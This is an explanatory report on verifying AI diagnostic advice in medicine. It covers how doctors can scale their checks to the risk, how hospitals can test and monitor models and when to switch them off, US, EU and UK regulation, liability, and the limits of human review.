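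AI models can agree on an answer and still be wrong. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), when GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed, they were right in 91.3% of cases on one dataset and 77.6% on another, so about 9% and 22% of their shared answers were wrong. In *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, agreement among models ranged from 48% to 95% across 12 synthetic cases and tended to be lower for rare or region-specific diseases. Wu and colleagues found that using several models together can reduce harmful advice. A second model is therefore worth using if it is quick, provided the doctor gives it the original findings and not the first model's answer. The doctor should still check the chart when the models agree.

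### Matching the effort to the risk

Clinicians may object that they don't have time for these checks, especially if they are as busy as those at Penda. Robert Wachter told Scientific American that he has 15 minutes for an appointment and can spend the first 10 correcting what a chatbot told the patient. Doctors in Everett's trial averaged 10 to 12 minutes per case, with the facts already written out for them. Barone and colleagues accept that requiring clinicians to verify every generated sentence may be unworkable in a busy service.

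The objection holds for checking everything for every patient. But clinicians have to weigh the time a check takes against the harm it prevents. If a check takes two minutes and finds an important error in one answer out of 50, they spend 100 minutes checking for each error they find. That is too much time to spend avoiding the wrong moisturiser, but very little to catch a missed embolism. In the embolism case, looking at a letter and redoing one multiplication was enough to change the doctor's decision.

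The effort a doctor puts into checking should therefore depend on how severe an error would be, whether she could reverse it, and how well she knows the field, because omissions are harder to notice in an unfamiliar one. She can usually correct a poor choice of blood pressure drug at the next visit, but if she sends home a patient with a clot, she may not get the chance to correct the mistake. The first two steps take almost no effort and can apply to every patient. Using these criteria to decide when to take the other steps is a proposal based on judgement.

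| | Doctor knows the field well | Doctor knows the field poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or easily reversed harm | Check the key facts | Check the key facts and open the source |
| Severe or irreversible harm | Also look for omissions and contrary evidence, and redo the probability | Take all ten steps and ask a colleague before acting |

A doctor should judge the severity of a case by the worst plausible diagnosis, not by the model's first diagnosis. For example, if the model's first diagnosis for a woman with chest pain is a strained muscle, a doctor who judged severity by that diagnosis would think the case needed hardly any checking.

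In some situations, the doctor should not use the model's output. A patient who is collapsing needs treatment before anyone consults a model. If the answer depends on something the model did not receive or could not read, such as an examination finding or a blurred scan, the doctor should supply it or work without the model. If the model gets a decisive fact wrong, she should discard its conclusion and start again with the correct fact, because the error may have affected the rest of the answer. She should also set the output aside when a mistake could cause serious harm and she has no knowledge, source or colleague to check it against. A specialist's advice may take longer to get, but the specialist can question the patient and notice what the record leaves out.

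## What hospitals and regulators need to check

A doctor who took all ten steps with every patient would still be unlikely to discover a rare fault in the model. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a severe error, and she asks about 37 questions a month, the average for active physicians on OpenEvidence. She would receive such an answer about once every two years and might not recognise it. Her chance of receiving two in the same year, which might make her suspect a pattern, is about 7%. A hospital with 500 such doctors would receive more than 200 of these answers a year. If many of them concern the same drug in patients with failing kidneys, someone who sees all the doctors' reports can find the fault, even though most of the doctors would see at most one case a year.

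In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), two American organisations, published guidance on how hospitals should check AI tools. The Joint Commission sets standards for healthcare organisations and accredits hospitals, and CHAI is a nonprofit founded by clinicians. The two organisations advise hospitals to validate tools locally before deployment and to monitor them continuously, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is not binding.

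The table shows a fuller sequence of checks. Most of the examples come from Penda's clinics, and they show that a step is feasible but not that it makes patients safer.

| Step | Problem it can reveal | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Define the permitted use | Use on patients or tasks that nobody tested | AI Consult comments on five fields of an outpatient record |
| Test on local records | Poor performance on the hospital's own patients | o1 on 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess |
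| Silent trial | Missing data, too many alerts | AI Consult with its alerts hidden from half of the clinicians |
| Staged release with a comparison group | No benefit, or harm | Penda's random choice of clinicians |
| Monitor errors, overrides and outcomes | Gradual decline, ignored advice | Share of visits with unresolved red alerts |
| Review a sample of cases | Errors that nobody noticed | Physicians' review of 1,469 Penda visits |
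| Retest after every update | New faults | No hospital example, but experiments show the need |
| Report incidents | Rare harms | 12 patient safety reports at Penda |
| Set a switch-off rule | Delay in stopping a dangerous system | Physicians who could stop a patient's conversation with AMIE |

### Before clinicians see the output

The permitted use covers which staff may use the system, for which patients and decisions, and with what data. A hospital might allow a model to suggest further diagnoses for adults on the medical wards from typed notes, but not to read scans or advise on a patient who is collapsing. Later tests have to match that use, because good results on adults' notes do not justify using the tool on the children's ward.

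Local testing matters because a system may have learned patterns specific to the place where it was developed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites studies in which some systems for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned features of particular hospitals instead of signs of disease. It also cites a review of AI in radiology in which most systems did at least somewhat worse on external data. Those were image classifiers, but a language model could have similar trouble with a hospital's abbreviations, its laboratory units or a disease that is common only in its region.

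The Boston emergency-department experiment is a good template because it used the record as it stood at the time and hid the source of each answer from the graders. A hospital copying it should include patients whom the emergency department sent home. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA*, also lists regular bias audits and requests for the vendor's own bias data. A hospital can use the same test records to compare results by age, sex and language.

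Tests on old records cannot show whether the software will work on a busy ward. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the system on live patient data without showing its output to the treating clinicians. Staff may find that blood results arrive after the model has produced its output, or that the model would interrupt nearly every second visit, as AI Consult did at first. Because the model cannot influence the clinicians' notes, reviewers can also compare its output with the clinicians' independent decisions.

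A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to the advice. Before the trial starts, the hospital must also appoint someone to read the hidden output, with authority to tell the ward if it warns of a problem such as internal bleeding.

### Release and monitoring

A hospital should first give the system to only some clinicians or wards, preferably chosen at random. Without a comparison group, it might credit the model with an improvement that came from a quiet month or a new triage nurse. A comparison group can also show early that clinicians are not acting on the advice, as it did at Penda.

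After release, the hospital should track errors, overrides (when clinicians reject the advice) and what happens to patients, such as unplanned returns or moves to intensive care. The override rate may fall because the advice has improved or because doctors have stopped checking it. If reviewers find as many errors in the advice as before, the second explanation is more likely. The override rate can also be high when the advice is sound. At Penda, physicians judged most of the red alerts they reviewed to be sound, yet officers seldom followed them fully.

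Reviewers also need cases in which the clinician and the model agreed. Disagreements are easier to find and contain more errors per case, but nobody questions a mistake that both have made. Suppose they agree in 8,500 of 10,000 cases, with 2% of those decisions wrong, and disagree in the other 1,500, with 10% wrong. That makes 170 errors among the agreements and 150 among the disagreements, so a hospital that reviewed only disagreements would miss more than half of the errors.

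A sensible sample might take 150 cases from each group. If reviewers find three errors among the agreements and 15 among the disagreements, the hospital should not report an error rate of 18 in 300, or 6%. It has to weight each group by its real size:

overall error rate = 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% = 3.2%

### How much a clean sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen cases and find no severe errors. The true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 1%, the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no severe errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When reviewers find no severe errors in a sample of another size, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by n.

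| Cases reviewed, no severe error | Highest plausible rate | Severe errors this would allow in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, but the sample is too small to show that. If one case in 1,000 contains a severe error, a review of 300 cases has only about a 26% chance of finding any. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, physicians would need to review about 30,000 cases without finding a severe error. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours.

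The limits are also too low for particular groups of patients and when reviewers miss errors. If only 30 of the 300 patients were over 80, the rate of severe errors in that age group could be nearly 10%. If reviewers recognise only half of the severe errors, the limit for the whole sample doubles to 2%. Reviewers' standards also affect the result. At the rate a later audit found, Penda's review of 100 cases would have come back clean by chance only about three times in 10,000.

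Random review can find common faults and estimate their rate, but it is poor at finding rare harms. To find those, a hospital should review deaths, unexpected return visits, missed heart attacks and blood clots, and complaints, where they are most likely to appear. It can also test the model on a stored set of difficult cases. These targeted checks can't give an overall error rate, because the cases are not typical, but either may find a fault that needs fixing.

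### Updates, incidents and switching off

These results apply to one version of the system. A supplier may replace the underlying model, and hospital staff may change the prompt or the screen. Even small changes can affect the output. In the asthma experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a different answer format was enough to reverse Gemini 3.1 Pro's advice.

A hospital can keep a few hundred test cases and run them several times before accepting an AI update. It should compare the old and new versions case by case as well as on average. If errors fall from 15 to 10, seven of those 10 may still be in cases that the old version got right, and all seven could concern one disease. When medical guidance changes, the hospital has to update the expected answers and test again, even if the software is the same.

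A related regulatory tool is the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make and their limits, so that it doesn't need approval for each one. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses such plans and that a British commission recommends them. The plan binds the manufacturer, but a hospital should still ask in its contract for notice of every update.

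Some faults will become known only if staff report them. Voluntary safety reporting is one of the seven elements of the Joint Commission's AI guidance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. A useful report would give the AI tool's version, what the clinician entered, the full answer, how the clinician used it and what happened to the patient. Near misses are worth reporting too, because they can expose a fault before anyone is hurt. In Britain, clinicians can report problems with AI medical devices through the Yellow Card scheme, but many do not know this, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. A low number of reports may therefore reflect underreporting.

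The last safeguard is a rule, agreed before release, for switching the system off. The trigger could be a single serious injury that the advice probably caused, or the number of severe errors found in a monthly review. Suppose reviewers check 300 random cases a month and severe errors normally occur in 0.5% of them. A rule to stop at five severe errors in a month would cause a false alarm about once every four or five years. If the error rate rose to 2%, the rule would have a 72% chance of stopping the system in the first month and a 92% chance of stopping it within two months. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

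Someone on duty at night must have the authority to apply the rule, and the ward must be able to work without the system. A supplier can also withdraw a product at short notice, as OpenEvidence did in Europe.

### The American test of independent review

The FDA regulates software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device unless it meets four conditions in the law. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised twice in January, explains how the agency reads them:

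1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely mainly on them.

Under a strict reading of the third condition, software that gives a single answer is a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It gives paired examples to show which software this policy covers.

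| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, with one diagnosis if the others are highly improbable | Definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |
| Prediction of future cardiovascular events | Prediction of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings | The same software, if it also analyses the image |
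| Care pathway for chronic low back pain | Care pathway for back pain after an injury |

A doctor in a hurry cannot review the basis of the advice, so a tool for suspected pulmonary embolism might count as a device even if it reads only text. The National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could cover many areas of healthcare, which leaves developers with some uncertainty.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the intended users and patients, the inputs the software needs, how they developed and validated it, and what data they used. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. In the embolism case, if the display had listed "no recent surgery" among the facts used, the doctor could have compared that with the letter.

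These disclosures make checking possible, but do not ensure that it works, as the dermatologists' misplaced trust in CORA's sources showed. A tool could also meet the condition without a trial showing that doctors catch its errors, because the condition concerns what the developer intends the software to enable.

According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the January changes allow more products to reach the market without FDA review. A hospital's local test may therefore be the first independent test of some diagnostic tools. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes a new Joint Commission certificate for hospitals that can demonstrate governance, safeguards and monitoring. The certificate provides some outside scrutiny of a hospital's arrangements, but it does not certify the accuracy of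 a particular model.

### European and British rules

European law, as written, is stricter than US law. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (2017/745) places software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The software falls in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a person's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess products in all three classes before they are sold. A differential-diagnosis tool that an American company could sell at home without FDA review might therefore need outside assessment in Europe.

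The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many medical devices, but lawmakers have postponed them. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the provisional deal also aimed to clarify how the Act overlaps with the device rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The device regulation still applies in the meantime. The European Commission has also consulted on guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the trade body MedTech Europe fears legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules.

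OpenEvidence has left the EU and the UK. The Spanish-language article *OpenEvidence* reproduces the notice in which the company cites "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and names the AI Act among other rules. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* traces the news to a report of 28 April 2026 and notes that the Act does not apply in the UK. The notice does not mention an order from a regulator, so the withdrawal appears to have been the company's own decision. The Act only partly explains it, because the high-risk duties had not taken effect in April either. EU law does not exclude language models from diagnosis, since Prof. Valmed, the software in the ALLIANCE trial, has European approval.

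The UK has announced a new approach but has not yet changed its law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission, which reported on 10 September 2026. Under its main proposal, a new model would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation by performing well in practice. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, public access to safety information and stronger enforcement. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, many AI products currently enter the lowest risk class on their manufacturer's own declaration. The commission thinks some of them need more oversight before release.

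The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this does not immediately change the law. Hospitals that buy a model now must still follow the existing device rules. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

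### Who is liable

In England and the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence must generally show that the care fell below the standard of a competent doctor and caused harm. Doctors are not automatically protected from liability if they follow an AI system's advice, or automatically negligent if they reject it.

Suppose the doctor in the embolism case had accepted the model's 2% estimate and sent the woman home, and she had died there. The letter about her knee replacement was in the record, and a competent doctor would probably have read it. Her family would have a strong case against the doctor, even though the model made the first mistake. They might also have a claim against the hospital, which is usually liable for its employees' negligence and may have been negligent itself if it had ignored earlier reports of the same fault. A claim against the manufacturer would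 depend on whether the law treats the software as a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026.

If the model had recommended a scan and the doctor had refused to order one, the court would still ask whether a competent doctor could have made that decision with those findings. But the family's lawyers would have a written warning that she rejected, so a brief note of her reasons would help her. Doctors who fear having such a warning used against them may order scans they consider unnecessary, which would increase costs.

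Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that AI has no legal personality under the law of England and Wales, so an AI system cannot be a defendant and liability falls on people and organisations. It is less clear how liability will be divided among them. In the British commission's call for evidence, between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group thought that the legal framework was inadequate or had significant gaps. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures may overstate concern among doctors generally. The trade body techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that uncertainty about liability creates a "climate of fear" among developers and users.

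The commission recommends that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers state who is responsible for each risk control. Such a contract would help the doctor if, for example, the manufacturer had promised to warn of missing data and failed to. But a contract cannot remove a patient's right to sue, and many doctors use products that their hospital has no contract for.

### Chatbots that the hospital has not approved

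Clinicians often start using AI before their hospital approves it, as those in the Atlanta survey did. NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, integrated OpenEvidence only after its clinicians had started using it, according to Avvenire.

A general chatbot can fall outside almost every check described above. Whether device law in the US, the EU and the UK covers a product depends largely on the purpose for which the manufacturer offers it. The rules may therefore not apply to a chatbot sold for general use and not promoted for diagnosis, even if a doctor uses it to diagnose. The hospital has not tested the chatbot on local patients, gets no notice of updates and may have no record of what the doctor asked. If the advice harms a patient, the doctor may be unable to show which version she used. She may also have breached the patient's privacy by pasting in the notes, and her insurer may dispute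 that her policy covers such use.

Strict rules for clinical products could make this worse. A European doctor who has lost access to OpenEvidence can still use a general chatbot, with even less assurance about its medical answers. Nobody has measured how many doctors have made that switch.

Banning chatbots would make the hospital's position clear, but doctors who find them useful may keep using them without mentioning it. The hospital could instead offer an approved tool that is just as quick, and let staff report errors by unapproved ones without fear of punishment. It would then have some idea of what its doctors use. Doctors might mistake this tolerance for approval, so the hospital has to state plainly in its rules which tools it has tested.

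### Whether human review is an adequate safeguard

Regulators place much of the responsibility on the clinician who reads the output, with good reason. She can examine the patient, ask about what the record leaves out and weigh what the patient wants. She also answers for the decision, which gives her a reason to be careful. Harvard Medical School published recommendations from experts who thought clinicians should remain legally responsible for patient care. In the British commission's research, members of the public regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. Review also stops some errors. When CORA was wrong, the dermatologists kept most of their correct answers.

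The case against relying on it is that they gave up about a third of those answers, and that the Nigerian health workers could barely tell useful advice from the rest. The FDA itself warns that urgency increases automation bias. Toma and Yusupov argue that if AI takes over the routine cases, doctors will be left with the hardest ones while their expertise declines. This is an argument, not a result, but it fits the concern about lost skill in colonoscopy. It may also be unfair to hold a clinician responsible for errors that she has neither the time nor the information to find.

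On this evidence, human review is useful but not enough as the only safeguard. A hospital can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by giving them simulated cases with known errors. If the model makes a severe error in 1% of cases and clinicians catch 60% of those errors, a severe error will still reach the patient in 400 of every 100,000 cases. Raising the catch rate to 80% would halve that number, and so would using a model that made half as many severe errors, if clinicians still caught 60% of them.
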